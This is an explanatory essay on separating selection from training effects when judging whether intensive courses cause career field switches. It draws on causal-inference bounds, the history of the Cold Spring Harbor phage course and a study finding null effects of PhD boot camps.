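# Do Intensive Courses Cause Field Switches? Separating Selection from Training

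## Why alumni careers do not show what a course did

An intensive course is a full-time programme, lasting days to months, meant to bring people into a new field or teach them a new method. Such courses exist in subjects from laboratory biology to AI alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), and their organisers often present alumni careers as the result. They count field switches. A field switch is a lasting move of a person's main work into a field new to them, judged at a stated date by a stated measure, such as a job title or a run of publications.

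Counting the alumni who switched fields is fairly easy, but it is much harder to work out how many switched because of the course. People apply when they already want to enter the field, and the organisers then admit the applicants who look most promising. Many of the alumni who switched would have done so even if the course had been cancelled.

Alumni careers reflect both a course effect and a selection effect. The course effect, often called the training effect, is the difference that attending makes to a person's later career, by whatever route. The selection effect is the difference between attendees and other people that would exist even if nobody had attended.

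### Two outcomes for every person

Statisticians describe the problem with a model called potential outcomes, which *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (Greenland and Robins, 2009) traces to work by Jerzy Neyman in 1923. For a given applicant, let Y₁ be 1 if she would have switched fields two years from now after attending the course, and 0 if not. Let Y₀ be the corresponding value if she stays at home. The effect of the course on her is Y₁ − Y₀. She either attends or doesn't, so we can observe only one of these values, and the other is called her counterfactual.

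Averages over groups are more tractable. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, sets out the identity behind every comparison of this kind. Applied to courses, it reads:

attendee rate − non-attendee rate = course effect on attendees + selection effect

The course effect on attendees is the average of Y₁ − Y₀ among the people who attended. The selection effect is the average Y₀ of attendees minus the average Y₀ of non-attendees, which is the gap that would exist without the course. The identity needs no assumptions because it comes from adding and subtracting the same quantity, the rate at which attendees would have switched without the course. Nobody can observe that rate.

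Angrist and Pischke illustrate selection bias with a US health survey in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and everyone else averaged 2.07. The gap probably arises because ill people go to hospital, rather than because hospitals make people ill. Such a selection effect can completely hide the benefit of a treatment that works.

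The selection effect usually makes courses look more effective than they are. In an invented example that I will use from here on, 60 of 100 attendees have switched fields after two years. Of 100 comparable people who did not attend, with the same plans, ability and savings, 45 have switched. Of 100 ordinary members of the same profession who never thought of applying, 10 have switched. A brochure that compares the 60% with the 10% shows a gap of 50 percentage points, of which 15 are the course effect (60 − 45) and 35 are the selection effect (45 − 10).

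Real evaluators don't have the 45, so they have to find a comparison group of people who did not attend and whose careers stand in for what the attendees would have done otherwise. According to Greenland and Robins, this group must have the same average Y₀ as the attendees. It need not resemble them in any other way, and a group that matches them in age, degree and grades can still fail if its members wanted the new career less.

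An evaluator also cannot assume that selection always biases results in the same direction. *How Within-Study Comparisons can Inform Research and Evaluation Design* discusses a study of school vouchers by Anderson and Wolf, which checked other methods against a randomised experiment. The experiment showed no effect on mathematics scores. Non-random comparisons among eligible applicants often showed gains, while the same methods tended to show losses when applied to a wider sample that included non-applicants. One explanation is that parents applied when a child was struggling, but the better-placed families among the applicants took up the voucher. Something similar could happen with a course. Someone with a job offer in the new field has little reason to apply, so the applicants may include a fair number of people who had found no other way in.

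### Four types of attendee

Since Y₁ and Y₀ are each either 0 or 1, there are four kinds of attendee. Epidemiologists sort people the same way for exposures and diseases, and *Sufficient component cause simulations* gives their names for the types: "doomed" for people who get the disease either way, "causal" for those who get it only if exposed, "immune" for those who never get it, and "preventive" for those who get it only if unexposed. The table describes the four types in terms of courses and gives two sets of numbers that both fit the example.

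| Type of attendee | Switches with the course | Switches without it | Count if the course puts nobody off | Count if it puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches either way | yes | yes | 45 | 5 |
| Switches only with the course | yes | no | 15 | 55 |
| Never switches | no | no | 40 | 0 |
| Put off by the course | no | yes | 0 | 40 |

In both columns, 60 people switch with the course and 45 would have switched without it. Those 45 are the attendees who were already committed to switching, including anyone the course discouraged from doing so.

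Funders tend to ask what share of the switchers needed the course. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity: the chance that someone who attended and switched would not have switched otherwise. If the course puts nobody off, the answer is 15/60, or a quarter. Without that assumption, only a range is available. Write p₁ for the rate with the course (0.60) and p₀ for the rate without it (0.45). Tian and Pearl's bounds are then:

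- lowest possible share: (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%
- highest possible share: the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀, divided by p₁ = 0.55 / 0.60, or about 92%

Only 55 of the 100 attendees would have stayed out of the field without the course, so at most 55 can have needed it to enter, which sets the upper figure. Tian and Pearl prove that the bounds are sharp, meaning that no analysis of the same two rates can tighten them.

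The 92% case is absurd for any real course, which would have to convert everyone who was going to stay out while putting off 40 of the 45 who were going to switch. But milder versions are believable. Because the net effect has to stay at 15, each person the course puts off adds one to the number of switchers who needed it. If it puts off five people, 20 of the 60 switchers needed it (a third). If it puts off ten, 25 of the 60 did (42%). Some courses exist partly to let people find out that a field is not for them, so it is odd to assume that a course puts nobody off.

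The lower bound equals one minus p₀/p₁, so it reaches one half when attendees switch at twice the rate of comparable people. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a more than doubled risk as the test for legal responsibility. By that test, a course with 60 switchers would need a comparison figure below 30 before anyone could say that the course was more likely than not the reason a randomly chosen switcher changed fields.

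### Why a perfect trial leaves the question open

The range is this wide even with perfect data. The calculation already assumes that the 45 come from truly comparable people, as in an enormous trial with random admission. Such a trial establishes only the two rates. It does not show how the two outcomes pair up within each person, and the last two columns of the table differ in that pairing.

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) distinguishes estimating what an intervention is likely to do from establishing whether it was responsible in an individual case. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) gives the example of a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy. The trial results would be the same whether the medicine helped two in three children and harmed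 the rest, or helped one in three and had no effect on the others. In the first case it certainly helped Ann, while in the second the chance that it helped her is one half.

Favorable evidence about the steps between a course and a job adds little support for the claim that the course led to the job. An alumna may recall that she met her future employer in the second week, worked on a project with him and got a job from it. Dawid and colleagues calculated how much such evidence can help. With a uniform chain of arbitrarily many intermediate steps, all observed and all favorable, the lower bound for Ann rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. In the best case, the prescription is the only way to get the medicine, and the medicine cures anyone who would otherwise be sick. Knowing that Ann took it then puts the probability at two thirds. Contrary evidence can reduce the probability to zero, as it would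 if the alumna had signed her contract before the course began.

Traits that organisers record before the course help more. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes how Kuroki and Cai computed Tian and Pearl's bounds within groups of similar patients and averaged them. In a breast-cancer study of 192 patients, this lowered the upper bound on the share for whom the treatment made the difference from 0.237 to 0.168.

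The gain can be much larger when the trait predicts switching well. Suppose the application form in the invented example asks whether the applicant has already applied for jobs in the field. Of the 50 attendees who answered yes, 45 switched, compared with 42 of their 50 counterparts. Of the 50 who answered no, 15 switched, compared with 3 of their 50 counterparts. The totals are still 60 and 45. But at most 8 people in the "yes" group can have needed the course, since only 8 would have stayed out of the field without it, and at most 15 in the "no" group can have needed it, since only 15 switched. The ceiling therefore falls from 55 people to 23, and the share of switchers who needed the course now lies between 25% and 38%. This only works if the comparison group answered the same question.

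Data on people who chose for themselves can also narrow the range. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented drug example. In a trial, 16 per 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 per 1,000 die without it. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients choose the drug and 2 die, while 1,000 decline it and 28 die. Based on the trial, we would expect 28 deaths among those 2,000 patients if nobody took the drug, and 28 already occurred among those who declined it. So everyone who chose the drug would have survived without it, and the drug caused both deaths. The trial alone would have suggested that the drug caused only 12.5% of deaths among people who took it. Few courses are likely to have both kinds of data.

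Alumni can estimate what they would have done without the course, but there is reason to distrust these self-reported counterfactuals. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox compared participants' ratings of a US job-training programme with estimates from its randomised evaluation and found no relation between the two. The ratings did correlate with how well participants were doing afterwards and how much they had improved since before the programme. If alumni of intensive courses judge in the same way, those who do well will credit the course whether or not it helped them.

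### Sooner, or at all

So far, "switched" has meant "switched within two years". A course can also make people switch sooner without changing whether they ever switch, which is called acceleration. A second invented course shows how much the survey date matters in that case. The figures show how many people out of 100 work in the field during each year. For simplicity, nobody who enters the field leaves it.

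| Year after the course | Attendees | Comparable people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| 4 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Total years worked | 265 | 190 | 75 |

An evaluator who measures the effect after one year finds 30 points, while one who measures it after five years finds none. Both are correct, but neither measures the total effect. The bottom row shows that the course added 75 years of work in the field, or nine months per attendee.

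An attendee's type, among the four, can also change with the length of follow-up. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* notes that the types describe how people have responded by the end of a defined observation period. The same attendee can be someone who switches only with the course after one year and someone who switches either way after five. Whether the course "caused" her switch then depends on how "cause" is defined. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* cites a legal usage in which a cause is something without which the event would have happened later or not at all. By that definition, a course that only speeds up a switch still causes it.

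Medical statisticians have a standard measure for this, the average survival time up to a fixed date, which equals the area under the survival curve up to that date. *Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) proposes it for trials where a treatment's effect changes over time. The difference between two groups is the area between their curves. For a course, the curve shows the share of people who have not yet switched, and the area between the curves is the average time in the field that the course added. If people later leave the field, the evaluator should count the years they actually worked in it.

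The total still depends on how long the table runs. Stopping after two years would give 55 added years instead of 75, and the total keeps growing until the curves meet. Morfeld (2004) explains in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* that comparable groups are enough to estimate the total years of life lost to a hazard, provided the hazard never protects anyone, but that splitting this total by age at death requires untestable assumptions. Similarly, the 75 years are a sound total, but the table does not show which attendees gained them.

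Employment effects do change over time like this. *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes* (2017) evaluates Swiss programmes for the unemployed by adding up months in work. Participants were about 15 percentage points less likely than non-participants to have a job in the first three months, possibly because they searched less while attending. A small gain appeared around the end of the second year and then disappeared. By contrast, in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026), the effect of better placement on the share of months in work grew over three years. A single early survey would have given a misleading estimate of either programme's effect.

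### How a course can act

The course effect includes more than teaching. A course can give people skills they lacked, introduce them to future colleagues and employers, and supply a credential, which matters most to employers who have no other way to judge a newcomer. A stipend can pay for months that someone could not otherwise afford to spend on changing careers. A few weeks of the actual work also let people test their fit, and some then decide not to switch.

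Evidence on which routes matter most comes largely from job training. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) uses tax records to estimate how US training programmes affect earnings. The largest gains came from programmes that taught skills and also placed people in internships and jobs in a well-paid target sector; training alone raised earnings much less. The gains also lasted. Within five years, 90% of participants in one such programme, Year Up United, had changed jobs, and they still earned $5,762 a year more than their predicted earnings without it. These results concern earnings rather than field switches, and most people in job training are not researchers, but the pattern suggests that a course's connections to employers may matter as much as its syllabus.

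Counting field switches does not capture the value of testing one's fit. A person who learns in three weeks that she dislikes the work, and so avoids three years of it, has gained a great deal, but she lowers the course's measured effect on switching.

### Who would have had the job

A course can move its attendees into a field without making the field larger, because an alumnus's job might otherwise have gone to someone equally good. This is called replacement. If the field in the first example has a fixed number of posts, the 15 people who entered because of the course took posts that 15 others would have filled. The course effect on attendees is still 15 points, but the field has not grown.

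The careers organisation 80,000 Hours popularised the idea of replaceability with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, someone else would probably have done most of them. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours withdrew the simple version of the argument, in which a worker's direct contribution nearly cancels out. The employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is usually the top candidate and may be much better than the next one. The runner-up is also free to do something useful elsewhere, which has further effects. The post concludes that how much replacement matters is highly uncertain and varies by situation. In 2026 people were still disputing how much it matters in alignment hiring.

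Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in 235 local labour markets in France. They randomly set the share of job seekers in each market who would be offered help, from none to all, and then randomly chose who got the offer. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job. The gains then faded, so the help had sped up their move into stable work without lastingly improving their chances. The gains also seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who did not get the help.

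That second finding also implies that a course can lower the comparison group's switching rate, if alumni compete with that group for the same posts. Suppose 60% of alumni switch fields. Without the course, 50% of the comparison group would have switched, but alumni took some of their posts and only 45% did. The course's true effect on attendees is 10 points, but the evaluator reports 15. Only a design like the French one, which varies the share of people treated from place to place, can detect this.

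### Which evidence deserves more weight

*Risk of Bias in Experiments, Quasi-Experiments and Natural Experiments Across Disciplines* ranks study designs highest when they deal with both observable and unobservable selection. Motivation is the obvious unobservable factor here, and random admission deals with it because the organisers know exactly how people got their places.

Greenland and Robins stress that even randomly formed groups will almost always differ somewhat by chance, and that large differences are unlikely only when the groups are large. If the invented course had chosen its 100 attendees and 100 comparison people by lot, the 95% confidence interval around the 15-point effect would run from about 1 to 29 points. With 25 people in each group, closer to the size of many courses, it would run from about −12 to 42 points.

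Matched comparisons, for their part, can be better than their reputation. Chetty and colleagues checked theirs against 37 randomised trials of job training, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93. The typical error was $2,073 a year, against $2,126 for the trials themselves. Older matching methods did far worse on the same trials. The improvement took tax records for the whole US population, including five years of earnings before enrolment, and the authors would trust the method only in a domain where trials have already measured its errors. Intensive courses for researchers have nothing like 37 trials to check against, so for them the usual order holds, from weakest to strongest:

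1. Lists of alumni who now work in the field, with no comparison group.
2. Alumni's own estimates of what they would have done without the course.
3. Comparisons with people who never applied, matched on whatever the records contain.
4. Comparisons with rejected applicants, who wanted to enter the field but looked less promising to the selectors.
5. Comparisons of applicants just above the admission cut-off with near-miss applicants just below it.
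6. Admission by lottery among eligible applicants, with enough of them to keep chance differences small.

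## The Cold Spring Harbor phage course and the limits of alumni lists

The best-known claim for an intensive course rests on a list of its alumni. In the summer of 1945 Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had turned to biology, taught a three-week laboratory course at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island, on bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. One phage produces about 200 offspring in half an hour, which suited people who wanted to study heredity quantitatively. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945) advertised the course by mailing an outline to "interested persons", and set an admission test on the arithmetic of large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. The course ran for 26 successive summers, while phage research helped create molecular biology, the study of life at the level of molecules such as DNA.

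Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968) noted that many distinguished investigators had taken its summer courses before making their famous discoveries, and believed that they "often learned what was important to do" there. In the same passage, the laboratory added that it had to choose bright students to make this possible, so it described a selection effect as well as a course effect.

According to a memoir of Delbrück in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), well over 400 people took the course. Of some 130 who attended in the first ten years, at least 30 (23%) became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. The memoir concludes only that the course must have confirmed their initial interest. Other writers have gone further. Frederic Holmes, in *Reconceiving the Gene* (2006), quotes a description of the course as Delbrück's "method of bringing physicists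 into biology".

The early class lists fit that description badly. The first four courses had 47 students, and only two of them listed a physics department as their address: Philip Morrison of Cornell in 1947 and Seymour Benzer of Purdue in 1948. A few others were physicists affiliated elsewhere, but Holmes notes that biochemists made up a significant share of the early classes. Most students were also well into their careers. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1948) counted 30 of the 47 as active researchers with doctorates, and most of the rest were graduate students. Some had already started working on phages, including Seymour Cohen, a biochemist in the class of 1946 who had begun studying the chemistry of phage growth before he enrolled.

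### When each of them decided

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the atomic bomb project, took the course in 1947 with Aaron Novick of Argonne National Laboratory. Both are usually said to have decided to leave physics before they enrolled. The class list supports this for Szilard, since it gives his post as Professor of Biophysics at the University of Chicago (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1947). The laboratory printed the list in its annual report after the summer, so the title doesn't prove that he held the post in June. But a university is unlikely to have made him a professor of biophysics because he took a three-week course.

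Novick's case is less certain because the list gives only his employer, which fits either order of events. But he and Szilard enrolled together, stayed on after the course, and within weeks began joint experiments on crossing two strains of phage. They had probably planned something like this beforehand. This is an inference from their behaviour, and a dated letter would be much better evidence.

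The record for Gunther Stent, a physical chemist in the class of 1948, is much fuller. In his autobiographical essay *Gunther Stent*, Stent (1998) describes reading *What Is Life?* in his second year of graduate school. This short book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger presented the gene as a problem for physicists and drew heavily on Delbrück's ideas. Stent decided to join the search for the gene's structure. In the summer of 1947 he learned that Delbrück had a post at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and wrote to ask for a place in his laboratory. He then applied for a fellowship meant for young scientists who wanted to broaden their field, and was one of seven winners among 46 applicants.

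The course came up only after all this, in May 1948, when Delbrück met Stent in Chicago and said he assumed Stent wanted to work on phage. Stent agreed, and asked what phage was. Delbrück told him he would find out at Cold Spring Harbor that summer, before they all left for Caltech in September. The University of California, where Stent spent his career, describes the course as his initiation into the laboratory he had joined. He took the course because he had already committed to switching fields. The same annual report lists him twice, as a student on the course from the Illinois chemistry department and as a summer researcher from Caltech. Anyone who compared the class list with his later career would count him as a chemist whom the course turned into a biologist.

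Benzer comes closest to a counterexample. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he took the course while an assistant professor of physics "and parted ways with physics research for good". His own account largely agrees. In *Seymour Benzer*, an oral history recorded in 1990 and 1991, he said of the course, "Three weeks of that, and I was converted" (Benzer, 2002). He had no fellowship or biology post waiting. He went back to Purdue, told his department head that he wanted to try biology, and got a year's leave, which he spent working on phages at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He then spent two years at Caltech and one at the Pasteur Institute in Paris.

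But the interview also shows how far Benzer had moved toward biology before the course. A colleague had told him about mapping genes on chromosomes, and he had read *What Is Life?* and visited a neurophysiologist in Chicago to ask about nerve conduction. He said he was already interested in biology when he received his doctorate in 1947, and that this may be one reason he missed discovering the transistor. At a physics meeting in Indiana, a friend took him to dinner with Salvador Luria, Delbrück's main collaborator. Benzer asked Luria whether he knew anyone who worked on viruses. Luria worked on them himself, and suggested the course.

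So Benzer was looking for a way into biology and had met one of the leaders of phage research before he signed up for the course. Without it, he might have stayed in physics or gone to Luria's laboratory a year or two later. It seems at least as likely that the course sped up his switch as that it caused it. The order of events is consistent with the course having had an effect, which is hardly true for Stent, but it can't show how large the effect was.

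The geneticist Gordon Lark had no field to switch from when he took the course. Lark (2015) recalled that at eighteen his education had no focus, and that Szilard advised him to spend a summer on either the phage course or a microbiology course at Pacific Grove, California. After several visits to Szilard and Novick's laboratory, they settled on Cold Spring Harbor. The course may have mattered a great deal to him, but without it he would probably have gone to Pacific Grove, so his counterfactual is another intensive course.

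### Physicists who came another way

Delbrück himself moved into biology without any such course. *Engineering and Science*, Caltech's magazine, traces his motivation to a 1932 lecture by the physicist Niels Bohr. Jean Weigle, who headed the physics institute at the University of Geneva, came to phage research through Delbrück's Caltech laboratory in 1949, according to a memoir from the National Academies Press. Francis Crick, another physicist, entered biology in England.

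The National Academy of Sciences names six people who belonged to the phage group when Benzer joined: Delbrück, Luria, Alfred Hershey, Szilard, Stent and James Watson. Delbrück and Luria started the course. Of the other four, Szilard and Stent appear on the class lists for 1945 to 1948, while Hershey and Watson do not. Hershey was working on phages before the course existed, and Watson learned about them as Luria's graduate student. Four famous names are a poor sample, but they show that a person could become prominent in the field without taking the course.

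Schrödinger's book is a rival explanation for the whole migration. Benzer, Stent, Watson and Crick all found it inspiring. In *Waiting for the Paradox*, Stent (1966) thought it had never been clear why the book made such an impact, because its ideas were neither new nor original. Explaining the migration by the book raises the same selection problem as explaining it by the course. Holmes cites the historian Robert Olby's remark that the book's readers found in it what they were looking for, and nobody has a list of the physicists who read it and stayed in physics.

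### What an alumni list leaves out

The 23% in Delbrück's memoir has no comparison group. Some of those 30 people were bacterial geneticists or close to it when they enrolled, and the rest had chosen to spend three weeks of their summer on phages. To estimate the course's effect, a historian would need people with the same interest who did not attend. One possible comparison group is the 39 unsuccessful applicants for Stent's fellowship, who had also asked for money to change or broaden their fields. Their careers would be better evidence about the fellowship than about the course, but would at least show how often such people changed fields anyway.

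Modern programmes are better placed to collect such data. *The Impact of Postgraduate Health Technology Innovation Training* reports a survey of 114 alumni, one to 14 years into their careers, of Stanford's Biodesign fellowship, a longer programme that teaches people to invent medical devices. It compares them with finalists whom the programme did not select, and finds that alumni more often stayed in healthcare and, more strikingly, in health technology innovation. The paper notes that this suggests a benefit without proving one, and that many more of the alumni had medical degrees, which could explain part of the healthcare gap. Although the finalists had also wanted to join the fellowship, they differed from the alumni in something as basic as their profession.

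Tracking alumni well does not make up for the lack of a comparison group. *Building a biomedical pipeline* covers a summer research programme at the College of Idaho, which admitted 103 of 359 applicants from 2005 onwards. Of the participants, 99% completed a bachelor's degree. This figure comes from the registrar, so it does not depend on who answers a survey. But a programme that takes fewer than a third of its applicants will mostly take students who were going to graduate anyway. The natural comparison, which is missing, is the graduation rate of the 256 applicants who were not admitted.

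Alumni lists also tend to omit people who did not succeed in the new field. Morrison was in the same class as Szilard and Novick but made his career in physics and astronomy, so he rarely appears in histories of molecular biology. Harvey Rothberg and Marian Willis, also in that class, appear even less. A reader who knows the course only from biographies will read about the 30 recognised researchers and few of the other 100, and will conclude that nearly everyone who took it changed fields.

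Surveys can lose people in the same way. Suppose 60 of a course's 100 alumni reply, and 45 of them work in the field. The organisers can report 75%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the other 40 work in the field, to 85%, if all of them do. People who have left the field may well be less inclined to reply.

Memory also distorts the record. When asked in 1990 who else had taken the course, Benzer named four of his 13 classmates: an epidemiologist, a future Harvard professor, a future professor at the University of Southern California, and Stent. He placed the Harvard professor at Harvard, although the man's address in 1948 was the US Public Health Service and Cornell Medical School. He also remembered "physicists" in the class, but nobody else on the list came from a physics department. These are small, understandable slips after 42 years, but they all bring the class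 closer to its later reputation.

Stent wrote that after reading *What Is Life?* he assumed Delbrück had probably died in the war, and that he learned otherwise only in 1947. Yet Martha Baylor, the friend who recommended the book, ran the electron microscope in Stent's department and had been one of Delbrück's six students in 1945. Either she never mentioned this to Stent, or he embellished the story over the following fifty years. If she recommended the book because of what she had heard at Cold Spring Harbor, the course influenced Stent through her about two years before he attended. Comparing attendees with non-attendees would miss that kind of effect, or even count it against the course.

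Successful people also have a reason to look for the moment their success began. Like the job-training participants whom Smith, Whalley and Wilcox studied, eminent scientists may rate a programme by how well they did afterwards. This bias may affect Anthony Fauci's account of his own career. Courses are also hard to separate in memory from the people who ran them. In *One must reconstitute the functions of interest from purified proteins*, a scientist credits the Woods Hole physiology course of 1962 and 1963 with teaching him the value of an interdisciplinary approach. The head of that course was his undergraduate mentor, with whom he was already doing research, so he might have learned this from his mentor in Illinois without taking the course.

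### What the records can establish

Class lists and memoirs are good evidence of who met whom. Benzer's laboratory partner in 1948 was Margaret Lieb, who taught him to hold a pipette without contaminating the sample. He and Stent were classmates that summer, and by the autumn of 1949 both were among the six research fellows in Delbrück's laboratory.

They can also establish the order of events, which is more useful for ruling out a course effect than for proving one. Stent's fellowship came before the course, so the course cannot have caused him to apply for the fellowship. Benzer requested leave after the course, but that order would also fit a plan he already had. The date of a move also depends on the measure. Benzer stopped doing physics research in 1948 but stayed on Purdue's physics faculty for years, so his switch would appear much later if dated by his job title than by his research.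 Publication records offer a more uniform way to date such moves.

The records are most informative about methods. In *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, Maloy argues that new experimental methods often let scientists answer questions previously out of reach, and credits the courses with giving generations of researchers hands-on experience. The 1948 course offers a small test of this. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the instructors added two experiments that year, one on how fast antibodies inactivate phages and the other on the effects of ultraviolet light. Stent spent the rest of the summer measuring the rate of antibody inactivation and worked out an equation for it. Benzer's first project at Oak Ridge was on photoreactivation, in which visible light revives phages that ultraviolet light has inactivated.

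Other people at Cold Spring Harbor were studying radiation damage in phages that summer, and Luria gave a seminar on it alongside the course, so Benzer may have got the idea outside the teaching laboratory. But neither man had worked with phages before June 1948, and both were doing phage research within months. There is much stronger evidence that the course taught them how to do this work than that it made them want to do it.

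## Boot camps for doctoral students in the life sciences

Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) studied whether modern short courses teach lasting skills, as the phage course seems to have done. In *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, they followed 294 people who started life sciences PhDs at 53 US institutions in autumn 2014. Just before or just after their first year, 48 of them attended a boot camp (two days to two weeks) or a summer bridge programme (four to eight weeks). Over two years, the 48 showed no detectable advantage over the other 246.

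Two US government funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then had nearly $28 million in active awards supporting such courses. The evidence for these courses came mostly from participants who said they had found them useful.

### Measures and results

The main test of skill was the students' scientific writing. Each student submitted a sole-authored research proposal or report from before the PhD and another from the end of each of the first two years. Two biologists with doctorates scored every piece blind, giving 0 to 3 points for each of 13 skills, such as framing a testable hypothesis, designing an experiment and analysing data. Students also rated their own ability at ten research tasks and listed their publications, which the researchers verified. They completed further questionnaires about their sense of belonging to a research community,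 their commitment to the degree, and their relations with supervisors and departments.

Feldon and colleagues adjusted every comparison for gender, then repeated them all, also adjusting for ethnic minority status, international status and the amount of undergraduate research experience. They worried that universities might send students to boot camps because the students seemed likely to drop out.

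Each set contained 115 comparisons, so about six should pass the 5% significance threshold by chance. Two passed in the first set and four in the second, all in favour of students who had not attended, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Participants also did no better at data analysis, programming, experimental design or academic writing, the skills their boot camps had most often taught. The programming result means little, though, because neither the scoring scheme nor the self-ratings had an item on programming.

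### Why satisfied students are weak evidence

Feldon and colleagues had predicted no difference, because people generally learn more when they spread their study over a long period. They cite a university statistics course taught in two versions with the same content and activities. Students who took it over six months understood more than those who took it over eight weeks. Yet learners tend to feel that concentrated teaching works better. Feldon and colleagues say that learners "conflate the intensity of the experience with its effectiveness". Teachers may misjudge short courses too, since staff who praised one such format liked it partly because it cut their teaching load.

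Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses to either lectures or active classes with the same content. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* reports that students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. Many boot camps consist largely of hands-on work, so this error would lower participants' ratings, while the error about intensity would raise them. An evaluator therefore can't correct a satisfaction survey just by lowering the scores a little.

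Organisers still use such surveys. In *Biosciences Proposal Bootcamp* (2020), 96% of respondents were satisfied, and in *Building capacity for HIV and implementation science among students* (2025), 90% of participants were "very satisfied" and the rest "satisfied". Exit surveys of alignment courses have the same weakness.

### The reply from The Carpentries

In December 2017, The Carpentries, a non-profit that runs two-day workshops on programming and data for researchers, published a reply by Karen Word titled *When Do Workshops Work?* Word accepted that spreading teaching out works better and admired the effort put into scoring student writing. But she thought the study could not support many readers' conclusion that short courses don't work.

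One objection was that the study pooled boot camps with different aims. Some concentrate on statistics, others on writing or on helping newcomers settle in. If 12 of the 48 students attended a writing boot camp and improved by half a standard deviation, the average for all 48 would rise by only an eighth of a standard deviation. The actual dilution was probably milder, since 21 to 26 of the 48 had been taught each of the four most common skills, but it would still roughly halve any gain.

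Word also argued that two years of doctoral training could mask the effect of a few days, because students who skipped the boot camp would learn the same things from courses and supervisors. Boot camps may therefore speed up learning, and a first test at the end of the first year would come too late to detect it. Some evidence that Feldon and colleagues cite supports this. Eight summer programmes for new undergraduates slightly raised the share who passed mathematics and writing courses in their first semester, but the advantage faded within two years. If everyone catches up, boot camps have little lasting value for PhD students, though they could still matter a great deal to someone who would get no other training.

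According to Word, most people The Carpentries taught had to choose between a short course, teaching themselves, and going without training. There are too few instructors to offer everyone a full course in data analysis, and working researchers often can't attend one for a whole semester. Feldon and colleagues did not study people in that position. A two-day workshop that admitted people by lottery did show effects, which is better evidence for the general claim that a short course can work.

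Word also cited The Carpentries' own survey of 530 former participants, most of whom had attended at least six months earlier. Among all respondents, 77% felt more confident with the tools they had learned, and 54% said the workshop had led them to make their analyses more reproducible. The share using the tools daily had risen by 14.5 percentage points. She argued that self-reports measure confidence and daily habits better than they measure skill, which is reasonable, as people know roughly how often they write code. But the survey had no comparison group. About a third of respondents were graduate students, and many of them would have programmed more as their research progressed, even without a workshop.

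Jordan, Corvellec and colleagues (2018), in *Short-format Workshops Build Skills and Confidence for Researchers to Work with Data*, report 504 responses from former participants, about 5% of the nearly 9,200 email addresses in the database. Many messages never arrived, and the organisers sent no reminders. In an earlier report on the first 476 responses, *Analysis of the Carpentries’ Long-Term Feedback Survey*, Jordan, Marwick and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that people with good experiences are more likely to reply. Of those 476 people, 26 had become Carpentries instructors, so the sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts. Even so, only 27% of those who answered the question said the tools had contributed to their academic writing, an outcome closer to what Feldon and colleagues measured.

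Four contributors to The Carpentries' reply, including Williams, later moved towards the position they had criticised. They co-wrote *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* (Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues, 2023), which describes the boot camp study as the most extensive independent one to date. It warns that short courses may work much less well than people realise, and recommends ways to improve them.

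### What 48 students can rule out

The paper gives no power analysis, which would show how large an effect the study could reliably detect. For a single comparison of two groups, a rough version is:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(1/48 + 1/246) ≈ 0.44 standard deviations

The multiplier of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of passing the 5% threshold. A benefit of 0.44 standard deviations would lift the average participant from the middle of the non-participants to about their 67th percentile, which would be a large effect for a course that may have lasted two days. After the correction for 115 tests, a benefit confined to one measure would have to reach about 0.7 standard deviations. David Martin, a bioinformatics lecturer at the University of Dundee, thought on a quick reading that the comparisons involved only 20 to 30 participants. With 25, the uncorrected figure rises from 0.44 to 0.59.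 Adjusting for students' earlier scores would lower these numbers somewhat, but a small study that predicts no difference is still likely to find no significant one.

Any single comparison had only about a one-in-four chance of showing a true advantage of 0.2 standard deviations as significant at the 5% level. But if participants had been that far ahead on every measure, roughly 28 of the 115 comparisons should have significantly favoured them, and none did. The expected count is only a guide, because the measures overlap and come from the same 48 people. The results still make a broad advantage of that size unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate gain in one or two skills.

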